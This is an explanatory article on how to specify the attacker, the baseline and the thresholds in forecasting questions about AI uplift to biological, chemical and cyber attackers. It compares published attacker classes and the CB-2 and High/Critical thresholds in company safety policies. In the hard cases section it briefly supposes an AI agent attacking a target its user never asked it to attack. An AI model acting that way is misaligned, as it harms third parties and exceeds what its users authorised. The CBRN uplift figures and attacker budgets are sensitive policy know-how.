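# Specifying the Attacker in Forecasting Questions About AI Uplift

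## Why an AI uplift question must say who is being helped

A forecasting question asks about a future event whose outcome people can later check, and forecasters answer it with probabilities. Metaculus, an online platform, collects and scores forecasts on topics such as oil prices, health emergencies, rocket launches and AI. The simplest questions have two possible answers, YES and NO. A person or body called the resolver determines the answer by applying written conditions called the resolution criteria. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* describe these criteria as "the backbone of any forecasting question", and elsewhere Metaculus compares them to a legal contract that forecasters accept as the basis for their score. If two careful people reasonably read the same criteria differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own.

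Even everyday words can make a forecasting question hard to resolve. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling a cultured animal product for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear how to settle the bet because nobody had defined "regularly sell" or "restaurant", and an arbiter had to intervene.

AI uplift questions use vaguer words than "restaurant". They ask whether AI makes it easier for someone to carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and the answer can change completely depending on who the attacker is.

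### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or the saving in time or cost, that AI brings over a stated baseline. The baseline is whatever the attacker could have used anyway, most often internet search. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, similarly defines uplift as the extra ability a non-expert gets from the model beyond what public tools provide (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). So a model can score highly on a test of dangerous knowledge and still provide no uplift, if a search engine would have helped the same person just as much. Researchers usually measure uplift with an uplift study, a controlled trial in which one group works with the model and another works without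 it; *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces one company's similar definition.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how several organisations define "uplift" and finds that their definitions contradict one another. A RAND paper defines it as any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute applies the term to bad actors and harmful real-world tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means changes in performance from one model version to the next, which involves no attacker. *Principles and Guidelines* also notes that "uplift" presupposes improvement, whereas a trial can find no effect or a harmful one. A forecasting question should therefore allow for the possibility that AI confidently misleads its users.

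A question should name the baseline and give its date. Suppose a novice succeeds at some task 1% of the time with a search engine, 4% with last year's model and 5% with this year's. The new model multiplies the novice's chances by five compared with search, but by 1.25 compared with its predecessor. In biology, the baseline is also hard to measure. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), reporting the views of experts, attributes this to uncertain data and the role of tacit knowledge, the laboratory skill that people learn by doing the work rather than by reading about it.

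Nobody can stage real attacks as an experiment, so studies measure a proxy, which is a result, such as success at a harmless laboratory task, that stands in for success in a real attack. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* treats a proxy as fine as long as it provides substantial information about what the question writer cares about. Another common term is the base rate, which is how often the event has happened in a comparable population, leaving aside the effect of AI.

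### Four attackers

Writers of uplift questions usually have one of four attackers in mind. A lone novice has no work experience in the relevant field and lacks nearly everything, including knowledge, practical skill, equipment, money and colleagues. A trained graduate student has general knowledge and working habits, but lacks a specialist's experience and the support of an organisation. An established group can pool skills and pay for premises, but it may still lack a particular specialist, and it has to stop more people from revealing its plans. A state programme has specialists, laboratories and private data, and its main constraint is time.

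Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review article, expect AI to help these attackers in different ways. Lone actors gain information and troubleshooting, but their limited expertise and the physical work still hold them back. Organised groups can turn the same information into working capacity. States may get less relative uplift because they start so high, yet even a modest improvement could have greater "absolute significance" when a whole programme stands behind it. (By "absolute" they mean how much the improvement matters. Below, the word refers to percentage points.)

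### One AI system, several answers

The following numbers are invented. Four attackers attempt the same project, first with internet search alone and then with AI as well.

| Attacker | Success without AI | Success with AI | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lone novice | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 times |
| Graduate student | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 1.5 times |
| Established group | 50% | 52% | 2 points | 1.04 times |
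| State programme | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 1 time (no change) |

Relative uplift is the ratio between the two success rates, and on that measure the novice comes first by a long way. Absolute uplift is the difference between them in percentage points, and there the student comes first. The state programme is last on both. But suppose AI also lets it finish several months sooner. Then it may well come first on time saved. (Only "may", because a time saving is hard even to define for an attacker who nearly always fails. Most novices have no finishing date to bring forward.)

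In the table, AI at least doubles the success rate for the novice but not for the student. It adds at least five percentage points for the student but not for the novice, who falls one point short. A YES/NO question using either threshold would therefore have different answers for the two, and knowing one answer isn't enough to work out the other.

An attacker who succeeds with probability *p* without AI can add at most 1 − *p* to that probability, and can multiply it by at most 1/*p*. For the state programme, which starts at 95%, those limits are five percentage points and a factor of about 1.05. A question about whether AI will double a state programme's chances must therefore resolve NO, however good AI becomes. A novice starting from 1% could improve their chances up to a hundredfold.

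Writing "individuals" or "non-state actors" to cover several attackers at once makes the problem worse, because the answer can then depend on the mix of people recruited. If a trial recruits novices and students in equal numbers, its success rate goes from 10.5% to 17.5%, a factor of 1.7, so the doubling question resolves NO. If it recruits nine novices for every student, the rate goes from 2.9% to 7.5%, a factor of 2.6, and the question resolves YES. The AI system, the task and the gain for each kind of person are the same in both trials.

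The group with the largest uplift per attempt would not necessarily account for most of the additional attacks. If twenty novices try for every student who does, the novices together account for 0.8 extra successes on average and the student for 0.1, even though the student's absolute uplift per attempt is more than twice as large. Estimating the number of attempts requires base rates, which an uplift study does not supply.

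### Why uplift does not follow skill

Capability usually rises with skill. If novices with AI can do something, graduate students with AI almost certainly can too, and in the invented table success with AI rises steadily from 5% to 95%. Uplift is success with AI minus the baseline, which is success without AI, and the baseline also rises with skill.

Training has two opposing effects on how much AI helps a person. It makes them better at using AI. In their review, Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university biology may benefit more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. But training also leaves less for AI to add, and they expect specialists in the relevant field to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. The level of training at which AI helps most is an empirical question, and it could differ between tasks.

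In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimated what share of three groups of lone attackers could carry out the key laboratory step, now and after AI reached a certain level of ability as a laboratory coach. The share rises from about 20% to 40% for people with PhDs in hands-on biology, from 1% to 11% for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and from 0.1% to 1% for others. In these estimates, the ranking of the groups depends on how the gain is measured. PhDs gain most in percentage points (20, against 10 for bachelor's graduates and 0.9 for others), but bachelor's graduates gain most as a ratio (11 times, against 10 for others and 2 for PhDs). Using Righetti's rounded population sizes of 150,000, 20 million and 200 million, AI would newly enable about 30,000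 PhDs, 2 million bachelor's graduates and 1.8 million others. These are one author's estimates, and no trial supports the individual figures. Righetti also chose the ten-point gain for bachelor's graduates to define the level of AI ability in question, so it is not a finding.

Gupta and colleagues instead excluded people at both ends of the skill scale. They left out people with no technical education, except in nuclear scenarios, on the grounds that such people could not act on the model's guidance. They also left out people with medium or high skill, reasoning that these people can already plan or carry out an attack, so including them would inflate the measured effect. In a trial with a control group, the opposite seems true, because capable people would be in both arms and, if they had nothing to learn, would shrink the difference between the arms. The assumption that skilled people are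 already capable also fits badly with Righetti's estimate that four in five hands-on biology PhDs could not yet do the laboratory step. Gupta and colleagues have a better reason for focusing on low-skilled people, since the test in most company safety policies is whether a model enables people who previously posed no credible threat, but this is not evidence that skilled people gain nothing.

A YES or NO for novices does not imply the same answer for graduate students or experts. Results for individuals do not automatically apply to groups either. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) treats group or institutional uplift as something to understand separately when a study is concerned with that threat.

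### The missing estimand

A vague uplift question lacks what statisticians call an estimand, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. Drug regulators adopted a common guideline on estimands, the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (E9(R1), 2019), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes shared technical requirements for medicines. The guideline distinguishes the estimand from the estimator, which is the method of calculation, and from the estimate, which is the resulting number. It builds an estimand from four attributes and also requires the description to address "intercurrent events", which happen after treatment starts and change what the measurements mean.

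Here is what "Will AI provide significant uplift?" leaves blank.

| Part of the estimand | In a drug trial | Left open in the uplift question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment and its alternative | Which drug, compared with what | Which AI system, compared with search, older AI or nothing |
| Population | Which patients | Which attacker |
| Variable | What doctors record for each patient | A finished laboratory task, a written plan, the time taken |
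| Population-level summary | How to compare the two groups | Percentage points, a ratio, months saved |
| Intercurrent events | Patients who stop or switch treatment | Participants who give up, or who use AI when they should not |

Metaculus recommends that its question writers check whether a clairvoyant could say definitively if the criteria had been met, a test proposed by Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. This question fails the test because even a clairvoyant who knew every success rate in the invented table exactly could not say whether uplift was "significant".

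"Significant" is also ambiguous, because it can mean large or statistically detectable. Gupta and colleagues required a difference to pass a test at the 5% level and to amount to at least 10% of the measure's range. On a scale from 0 to 100%, that is ten percentage points. The invented student's rise from 20% to 30% would just reach this threshold, but the novice's rise from 1% to 5% would miss it, despite being a fivefold increase. Detectability depends on the attacker even more. Under the usual conventions (a two-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a trial needs about 280 novices in each arm to detect the novice's rise, and about 290 students in each arm to detect the student's. Detecting the established group's rise from 50% to 52% would take nearly 10,000 groups in each arm. Nobody will run a trial that large, so a question that requires statistically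 significant uplift for organised groups is almost certain to resolve NO.

The last row of the table matters when a participant in the search-only arm opens a chatbot anyway. One option in the ICH guideline is to count that person's result regardless, which measures the effect of giving people AI when they can also get it elsewhere. Another is to estimate what the person would have done had no chatbot been available. People who worry about uplift usually have the second in mind, but it requires assumptions that the trial may not be able to check.

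ICH also tells trial designers to start from the question and work towards the data. If a forecasting question doesn't specify the attacker, the data can end up determining the question, because the resolver will have to use whichever study exists, whoever it recruited. Romero-Severson and colleagues think a truly representative set of participants is probably impossible to find, and they assume that most uplift studies will recruit college students, who are likely to be well motivated and already familiar with AI systems. If they are right, "Will AI provide significant uplift?" will in practice be a question about uplift to college students.

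## The attributes that define an attacker population

A question writer who doesn't want the attacker to be college students by default has to describe the attacker precisely enough for a resolver to decide whether a given person or group qualifies. That description needs seven attributes: skill, number of people, money, facilities, time, intent, and backing by an organisation or a state. Labels such as "novice", "terrorist group" and "state actor" specify one or two of these, and readers won't all fill in the rest the same way.

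### What goes wrong when an attribute stays open

A definition of the attacker population needs a skill floor, the least training a member may have, and a skill ceiling, the most. Without a floor, "novices" include people who could not do the task with any amount of advice, and their failures in both arms of a trial pull the measured uplift towards zero. A hobbyist with ten years' practice would also count as a novice if there were no ceiling. Published definitions disagree about the floor. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes "scientifically naive" users as having no or very basic scientific knowledge or laboratory experience. Gupta and colleagues would have excluded many of these people from the biological part of their study because they had not taken a college-level course in the subject.

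Education is also only a rough guide to skill. Righetti sorts attackers by academic degree, partly because the data exist, but points out that one could sort them by wealth or "agenticness" instead.

The number of people can be ambiguous even when a question specifies a "lone wolf," which in Righetti's usage can be a group of up to five. Five people can divide the work and pool their savings. If the question's writer had one person in mind but the resolver allows five, a success by four friends would settle the question in a way that many forecasters never considered.

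The attacker's budget matters because advice can't replace money. In three of the four scenarios that Gupta and colleagues gave their participants, the attacker had $7,500 to spend, while Righetti's poorest attackers start at $10,000. If lack of money stops an attacker, a trial will find no uplift however good the model is, and a resolver who doesn't notice the budget will blame the model. Facilities raise a similar problem. Righetti's estimates of laboratory success assume that the attacker already has the equipment and that the police don't interfere. Someone will offer a result from a fully equipped university laboratory as evidence about a person working at home unless the question rules that out.

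Time limits in the literature run from hours to years. Gupta and colleagues gave participants six hours to write a plan from scratch and told the expert graders to allow for the weeks or months a real attacker might have. Righetti's test of an AI laboratory coach would last three months. The limit can determine the result, because if AI mainly makes people faster, a short trial will show a large difference in success rates, while a long trial may show none because both arms have time to finish.

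Study participants don't intend to attack anyone, so Gupta and colleagues gave theirs a profile of about a page describing an attacker's life history and motives, to help them plan from that person's point of view. A question still has to state how serious an attempt must be and what the attacker wants to achieve. Righetti counts people as pursuing the goal once they put in roughly a month of effort. If curious people who give up after a weekend also counted as attackers, the success rate would fall without any change in AI. The goal Righetti specifies is an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The $7,500 attackers were aiming for 100 casualties, so they could succeed and still fall far short of that goal.

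Sympathy for an organisation is easy to mistake for backing from it. Righetti's category of lone wolves includes people who share an organisation's ideology but don't act under its direction, such as Omar Mateen, who had jihadist motives but no formal links to ISIS. A resolver working from news reports could easily count such a person as part of an organised group.

### Three published schemes

Righetti sets out five classes of biological attacker, drawing on criteria from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

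| Class | People | Facilities | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-expert individuals | 1–5, none with more than an undergraduate degree | Basic set-up at home | $10,000–$1 million |
| Highly skilled individuals | 1–5 with relevant PhDs | Possible access to a university facility | $10,000–$1 million |
| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of relevant PhDs | Moderately sophisticated | $1 million–$100 million |
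| Moderately capable group | More than tens of relevant PhDs, plausibly with state affiliation | Purpose-built | $10 million–$1 billion |
| Highly capable group | World-class team from industry and academia, probably with state affiliation | State of the art | $100 million–$10 billion |

A question writer can use a row of this table almost unchanged, since each row specifies people, skill, facilities and money together. The writer still needs to add time and intent. Graduate students, the subject of many uplift questions, don't clearly fit any class, because someone with a master's degree has too much education for the first class and too little for the second.

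Budget alone doesn't determine a group's class, because the classes overlap. A budget of $50 million, for example, fits two of them. State backing doesn't guarantee a large budget either. According to figures that Righetti cites, South Africa spent about $30 million on its biological weapons programme, Iraq $80 million and the Soviet Union $35 billion, so spending by state programmes varies by a factor of roughly a thousand. The two smaller sums are of the same order as the $60 million or so that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, spent on weapons of mass destruction.

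Gupta and colleagues define only low-skilled individuals, with a separate definition for each kind of weapon. For chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, the minimum is one completed college-level course in a relevant subject (advanced high-school classes count), and the maximum is an unfinished undergraduate major or minor. For biology, a course in anatomy, nutrition or ecology doesn't meet the minimum. Nuclear scenarios have no minimum because the attack they had in mind was smuggling, which universities don't teach. The maximum is two courses in nuclear science.

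These rules are specific enough for a recruiter to apply to a transcript, but they still admit a wide range of people. A student who took one biology class years ago and a biology major a week from graduation both qualify. On the biology rules alone, a physicist with a doctorate who once took a genetics course also qualifies. Gupta and colleagues would exclude a new biology graduate as too skilled, while Righetti would call the same person a non-expert. Two questions about "non-experts" could therefore resolve differently for the same model if one used Gupta and colleagues' definition and the other used Righetti's.

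For cyber attacks, RAND, a US research organisation, published five levels of "operational capacity" in 2024, in a report on protecting AI models from theft. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the definitions, which come to this:

| Level | People and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
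| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3 (insiders) | Far fewer resources and less expertise than the ten | Not stated | Not stated | Significant access to the target |
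| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

RAND classified individual operations rather than the attackers who run them. The most capable states can run more than 100 operations a year at OC4 but only a handful of top-priority ones at OC5, so anyone writing a question about "an OC5 actor" needs to specify whether such a state's routine OC4 operations count. The budget also applies to the specific operation, so the resolver doesn't have to estimate the wealth of an entire organisation.

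Two features of the scheme suit defenders better than forecasters. First, each definition covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the one described, so every level has an upper limit on capability but no lower one. Read literally, OC3 includes amateurs. A writer who wants criminal gangs should ask for operations above OC2 and no higher than OC3. Second, OC3 groups gangs with disgruntled employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, which is a good reason to group them in a security plan. But an employee already has the access that a gang must gain through technical skill, so there's no reason to expect AI to help them equally. RAND describes the single scale as a simplification of several factors, and treats the levels' titles (such as "Amateur attempts") as examples that the definitions override,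 so a question that uses a title should also include the definition.

### Should a study leave out skilled people?

Random assignment weakens Gupta and colleagues' worry that skilled people would inflate the measured uplift. Skilled people instead dilute it, and the dilution can be large enough to change a trial's result.

Suppose that experts score plans from 0 to 100, and that low-skilled people average 20 with internet search and 35 with AI, while skilled people average 90 and 94. AI adds 15 points for the low-skilled people but only 4 for the skilled people, who are already near the top of the scale. This is a ceiling effect, which is unrelated to the skill ceiling. A trial with equal numbers of both groups in each arm would find averages of 55 and 64.5. The 9.5-point difference falls just short of the ten points that Gupta and colleagues require, so including the skilled people would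 hide the uplift among the low-skilled people.

An imbalance in skill between the arms can inflate the measured uplift. If skilled people make up 60% of the AI arm and 40% of the search arm, the averages become 70.4 and 48, and most of the 22-point difference comes from the uneven split of skilled people. Randomising within each skill group prevents this without excluding anyone.

The argument works better for measures that have no comparison arm, some of which Gupta and colleagues use alongside their main test. One averages the estimated chance of success over AI-assisted plans alone and compares the result with a fixed threshold taken from past plots. Without a ceiling, the skilled people in the invented example would raise the AI-assisted average from 35 to 64.5, even though AI helps them less.

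Skilled people might also raise the average because they gain more from AI, perhaps by asking better questions. That would be uplift, but to a different population, so a study should report the two groups separately.

Gupta and colleagues make a stronger argument for the ceiling when they appeal to company safety policies, which mostly concern newly enabled attackers. If a forecasting question resolves on a policy about non-experts, such as Amazon's, results for experts don't answer it. But the argument holds only for policies worded that way. OpenAI's "Critical" level for biological and chemical risks concerns help to experts with novel threats, and a study with this ceiling would have no participants who could test whether a model reaches that level.

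Even where the policy is about new threats, a degree is a poor way to identify them. Righetti estimates that some biology PhDs would succeed only with a good AI laboratory coach, so they are both experts and newly enabled. A question about newly enabled attackers should exclude people who could already succeed, whom a pre-test might identify, rather than everyone with a degree.

### Hard cases

Bruce Ivins was a US Army microbiologist whom investigators suspected of the 2001 letter attacks, and he never stood trial. If the suspicion was right, he was a lone attacker with an expert's training and access to a government laboratory. Righetti lists him as an example of a lone wolf, and he would fit among the highly skilled individuals. Gupta and colleagues would exclude him. RAND's levels are for cyber operations, but an attacker like him would fall with the insiders in OC3, alongside ten-person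 gangs. So "lone attacker" doesn't imply a weak attacker, as many writers intend it to. A question needs separate clauses for backing and access, because in this case no organisation would have directed the attacker, but his employer would have supplied the facilities. A writer who means a person working from home needs to exclude people who have a relevant laboratory at work.

Aum Shinrikyo is the opposite case. It had money, organisation and more than five people working on weapons, and in 1995 its members attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical agent. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, drew on insiders to trace the cult's difficulties in making chemical and biological weapons. Its biological programme failed (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). When the first edition of the 2012 report came out, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained this partly by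 saying that biological work needs "a hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe (quoted in CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

Question writers should specify skill by weapon, since an organisation could be competent in chemistry but not in biology. They should also define groups by what they have rather than by what they can do. If a question refers to a "capable group", the resolver may leave out Aum because it failed, and uplift can't raise the success rate of a population made up only of groups that would succeed anyway. (Righetti's labels use the word "capable", but the definitions are based on people, facilities and money.) Question writers also shouldn't assume that a group is more capable than an individual. Rose and colleagues (2024), whom Righetti cites, put the chance of success with a pandemic pathogen at 55–75% for highly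 skilled individuals and 40–50% for somewhat capable groups. These are judgements, and the ranges are close, but a single scale from weak to strong couldn't express them.

The question should classify attackers by their skill on the day the attempt begins, because they may learn a lot during a long attempt. Righetti stops the analysis at two years because the educational classes blur after that, since a science graduate who spends longer on laboratory biology could get a PhD. If skill were measured at the end of the attempt, a graduate who learned the techniques from an AI tutor would be reclassified as an expert, and the question would exclude a success that came from AI uplift. The question should also cap the length of the attempt and give the comparison group the same amount of time, because people learn a good deal in two years without AI.

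When a novice hires specialists, it is unclear whose skill counts. Gupta and colleagues applied their skill ceiling to the person writing the plan, but the plan covered "human resources" along with materials and equipment. A participant with one biology course could therefore propose hiring someone who knew more, if the $7,500 budget allowed it. A question writer can apply the ceiling to the organiser alone, in which case AI might also help with finding and managing experts. Or the writer can apply it to everyone who works on the project, paid or not, which would exclude a novice who hires two PhDs. Most readers of "a novice succeeds" would expect the stricter rule. Either rule is workable if the question states it, but a success by that novice would resolve YES under the first and NO under the second.

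The last case is a novice who relies on an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to do the work. Righetti expects near-future systems to automate some of the relevant research, and argues that a risk assessment needn't prescribe how AI produces its effect as long as AI makes the difference. This suggests applying the ceiling only to people and counting the agent as part of the AI whose effect the question measures. If a resolver counted the agent as a skilled member of the team, the population would exclude novices in the cases where AI helped them most.

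Agents also weaken the case for a skill floor. Gupta and colleagues' argument for one assumes that the model gives advice and a person carries it out. That is still a fair assumption for physical laboratory work, but in a cyber attack the agent may be able to carry out the steps itself, so a skill floor could exclude unskilled people who only need to ask an agent. Intent still has to come from a person. If an agent attacks something its user never asked it to attack, nobody in the population made an attempt, and the event should fall outside the question's scope.

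## The attackers named in company thresholds and in law

Many question writers rely on an AI company's definition of the attacker instead of writing their own. Their questions resolve on the company's statement that a model has reached a capability threshold, which is a level of AI ability that triggers stronger safeguards under the company's safety policy. The attacker in such a question is the one described in the policy, and any changes the company makes to that description while the question is open also apply to the question.

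### Reading a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it can give "novice" actors meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. The attacker is therefore the novice, whom OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. This definition sets a minimum level of skill but no maximum, although the word "novice" suggests one. The threshold doesn't mention money, facilities or the number of people. It also doesn't mention states, but the next column of OpenAI's table excludes them by describing the harm as terrorism by non-state actors.

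A model reaches OpenAI's upper threshold, "Critical", if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention when connected to the right equipment. A report of Critical could refer to either condition, and the second requires no human skill, so a question about experts has to exclude it explicitly.

An expert trying to reproduce a known weapon fits neither threshold. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), OpenAI found in April 2025 that its models o3 and o4-mini could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but placed both models below High because such experts already know a lot. The question "Will OpenAI report High?" can therefore resolve NO even while OpenAI reports that its models help experts.

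The table compares the biological and chemical thresholds of five companies. CB-1 is Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, and CB-2 is its threshold for novel ones. For Amazon, Google DeepMind and Meta, the entries come from short phrases that Gupta and colleagues quote or build on, and a dash means that a question writer needs to check the policy itself.

| Threshold | Skill | Resources | Verb of help | Baseline |
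| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | Basic relevant technical background | Not stated | Assist and enable | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no person at all | Not stated | Enable, or do the whole job | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | Significantly help | Not stated |
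| Anthropic, CB-2 (May 2026) | A team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Well resourced | Functionally substitute for the specialist | Recruiting the specialist |
| Google DeepMind | – | Low to medium | Give uplift | – |
| Amazon | Not a subject-matter expert | – | Give material uplift, so that the person can "reliably produce and deploy" | Publicly available research and tools |
| Meta | – | – | Give uplift | Textbooks, the internet and existing AI |

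OpenAI and Anthropic describe the novice in similar terms, but only OpenAI asks for a "relevant" background. A computing graduate who has never studied biology therefore fits Anthropic's wording more easily than OpenAI's. Amazon's phrase is looser still, because it covers anyone who is not a subject-matter expert, including a professor of history. Gupta and colleagues had to add their own lower and upper limits before they could recruit anyone.

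Google DeepMind sorts attackers by resources. In Righetti's scheme, individuals with relevant PhDs have the same budgets as non-expert individuals, so if one group is "low to medium resourced", the other probably is too. A result for PhDs could then be relevant to Google DeepMind's threshold but not to Amazon's.

The verbs require different amounts of uplift. Raising a novice's chance of success from 1% to 5% is arguably significant help, but a 5% chance is not reliable. A model could therefore cross a threshold worded like Anthropic's and fall well short of one worded like Amazon's, even with the same people attempting the same task.

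The baselines differ just as much. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and this baseline stays fixed as AI improves. Meta counts existing AI as part of the baseline. The same model can therefore show a large gain on OpenAI's baseline and a small one on Meta's. OpenAI's choice also makes studies harder to use, because a "search-only" arm in 2026 doesn't quite match 2021 conditions, since participants who search the web may now get AI-written answers.

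### Anthropic's upper threshold

The attacker in Anthropic's lower threshold has stayed the same for years. Anthropic (2024) referred to individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, and so did the versions of May 2025, February 2026 and April 2026. (The weapons did change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the threshold and added that the chemical or biological weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.)

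The upper threshold didn't exist in the 2024 policy. Anthropic added it on March 31, 2025, for models that could substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs", according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, specifies that these programmes have relevant expert teams and that the uplift could take the form of novel weapons design, much faster existing processes or far lower technical barriers.

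The next major rewrite, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), removed the reference to a state. It refers instead to "threat actors" and gives "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example, so other attackers can also qualify. It also raised the required severity of harm to far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Version 3.1 kept this wording in April.

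Version 3.3 followed on May 26. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, reproduces the new wording in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, taken from the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.8. The threshold now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. A well-resourced team could use such a model to do the whole job of a world-leading specialist, instead of having to recruit one of the few who exist.

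Suppose a question had opened in April 2025 and asked whether Anthropic would report, by the end of 2026, that a model had passed the company's upper threshold. If each version of the wording is read literally, three invented findings would resolve the question as follows.

| What the model does | March 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greatly speeds up a state programme's work on known weapons | YES | NO | NO |
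| Helps a private team of experts create a novel weapon far more damaging than COVID-19 | NO | YES | NO, if the team already has the specialist it needs |
| Lets a well-funded private team create a novel weapon without a specialist it couldn't recruit | NO | YES, if the damage could go far beyond COVID-19 | YES |

In every row, at least two of the answers differ. A forecaster who made a careful prediction about state programmes in 2025 could therefore lose points in 2026 because of a private team.

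Anthropic has described the May change in two ways. In the system card, it calls the new wording a clarification of what it had always meant. In the version history, it writes that the update "revises our threshold" so that it tracks the threat model better. These descriptions suggest different rules for forecasting questions that were already open. The resolver can apply the new wording to them if the change is a clarification, but if it is a revision, there is a stronger case for using the wording from the opening date.

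Anthropic supports the first reading by stating that its past arguments for why a model didn't cross the old threshold would also work for the new one. ConductAtlas points out that Anthropic made this judgement alone and that outside reviewers may disagree. If Anthropic is right, a NO under the old wording would remain a NO, but it doesn't follow that a model which crossed the old threshold would also cross the new one. The second row of the table describes a model that might not. This matters for any question decided by a crossing, and is part of the background to the dispute over Claude Mythos 5 and CB-2.

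The new verb also requires a different experiment. An ordinary uplift study measures help by comparing participants who have AI with participants who don't. To measure substitution, a researcher would have to compare a team that has AI with a team that has the specialist, and see whether the first does about as well. A large gain over having no AI wouldn't be enough, because the team with AI could still do much worse than the one with the specialist.

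Some question writers avoid these problems by asking about safeguards, which are easier to observe, but a company can change the safeguards it plans for a threshold. In 2025 Anthropic expected its upper threshold to require a new set of protections called ASL-4, so "Will Anthropic activate ASL-4?" looked like a reasonable proxy. In version 3.0, the company planned instead to apply protections at least as strong as the existing ASL-3 to a wider set of uses. A model could then pass the upper threshold without Anthropic ever activating ASL-4.

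Safeguards are also aimed at other attackers. The ASL-3 security standard concerns people who might steal the model, and the 2024 policy lists criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate spies among them. A resolver who searches the policy for "non-state" will find this list first, but shouldn't copy it into a question about uplift, because someone who steals model weights needn't be the person who builds a weapon.

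### Declarations made as a precaution

A company may announce that it is treating a model as above a threshold before it believes the model is. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to "act as though the model has surpassed" a threshold if testing couldn't show that the model was sufficiently far below it. This is sensible for a safety policy, since waiting for proof of danger could be disastrous. But many readers will take the announcement as a finding that the model is above the threshold, when it means that the company couldn't rule this out.

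OpenAI made a declaration of this kind in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer, as High in biology. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, OpenAI added extra safeguards to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 because it could not rule out that the models could help people create biological weapons. The attacker is still the novice named in the High threshold, but OpenAI had established only that it could no longer be confident that novices gained too little to matter.

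The questions "Will the company treat a model as High?" and "Will a model meet the definition of High?" can call for very different forecasts. For example, a company might treat a model as High whenever it sees at least a 10% chance that the model meets the definition, and might estimate that chance at exactly 10% for its next model. A forecaster who trusts that estimate should be almost certain that the company will treat the model as High, but should put only a 10% chance on the model meeting the definition.

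The same company can also move quickly from one kind of statement to the other. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that, after further evaluations, the company believed Astra met the threshold. The resolution of a question that closed on August 31 would depend on whether "cannot rule out" counts. OpenAI didn't call Astra the first model it was designating as Critical until September, which suggests that it didn't regard the August statement as a designation. But it had earlier adopted the High label for ChatGPT agent without claiming that the model met the definition. A resolver therefore can't rely on OpenAI's past practice, and the question has to state whether a precautionary declaration is enough.

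Astra also illustrates a threshold that names no attacker, because OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what the model does. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating them from start to finish. It reaches Critical if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or if it devises and carries out new kinds of attack from only a high-level goal. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a teenager, a criminal gang or an intelligence service would supply that goal, so a question about uplift to criminal gangs can't resolve on the Astra finding alone.

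### The Metaculus question on a "High" rating

Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) was about a "pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN", OpenAI's rating of a model before safeguards. The title does not specify an attacker, so forecasters had to find one in the framework that OpenAI published in 2023.

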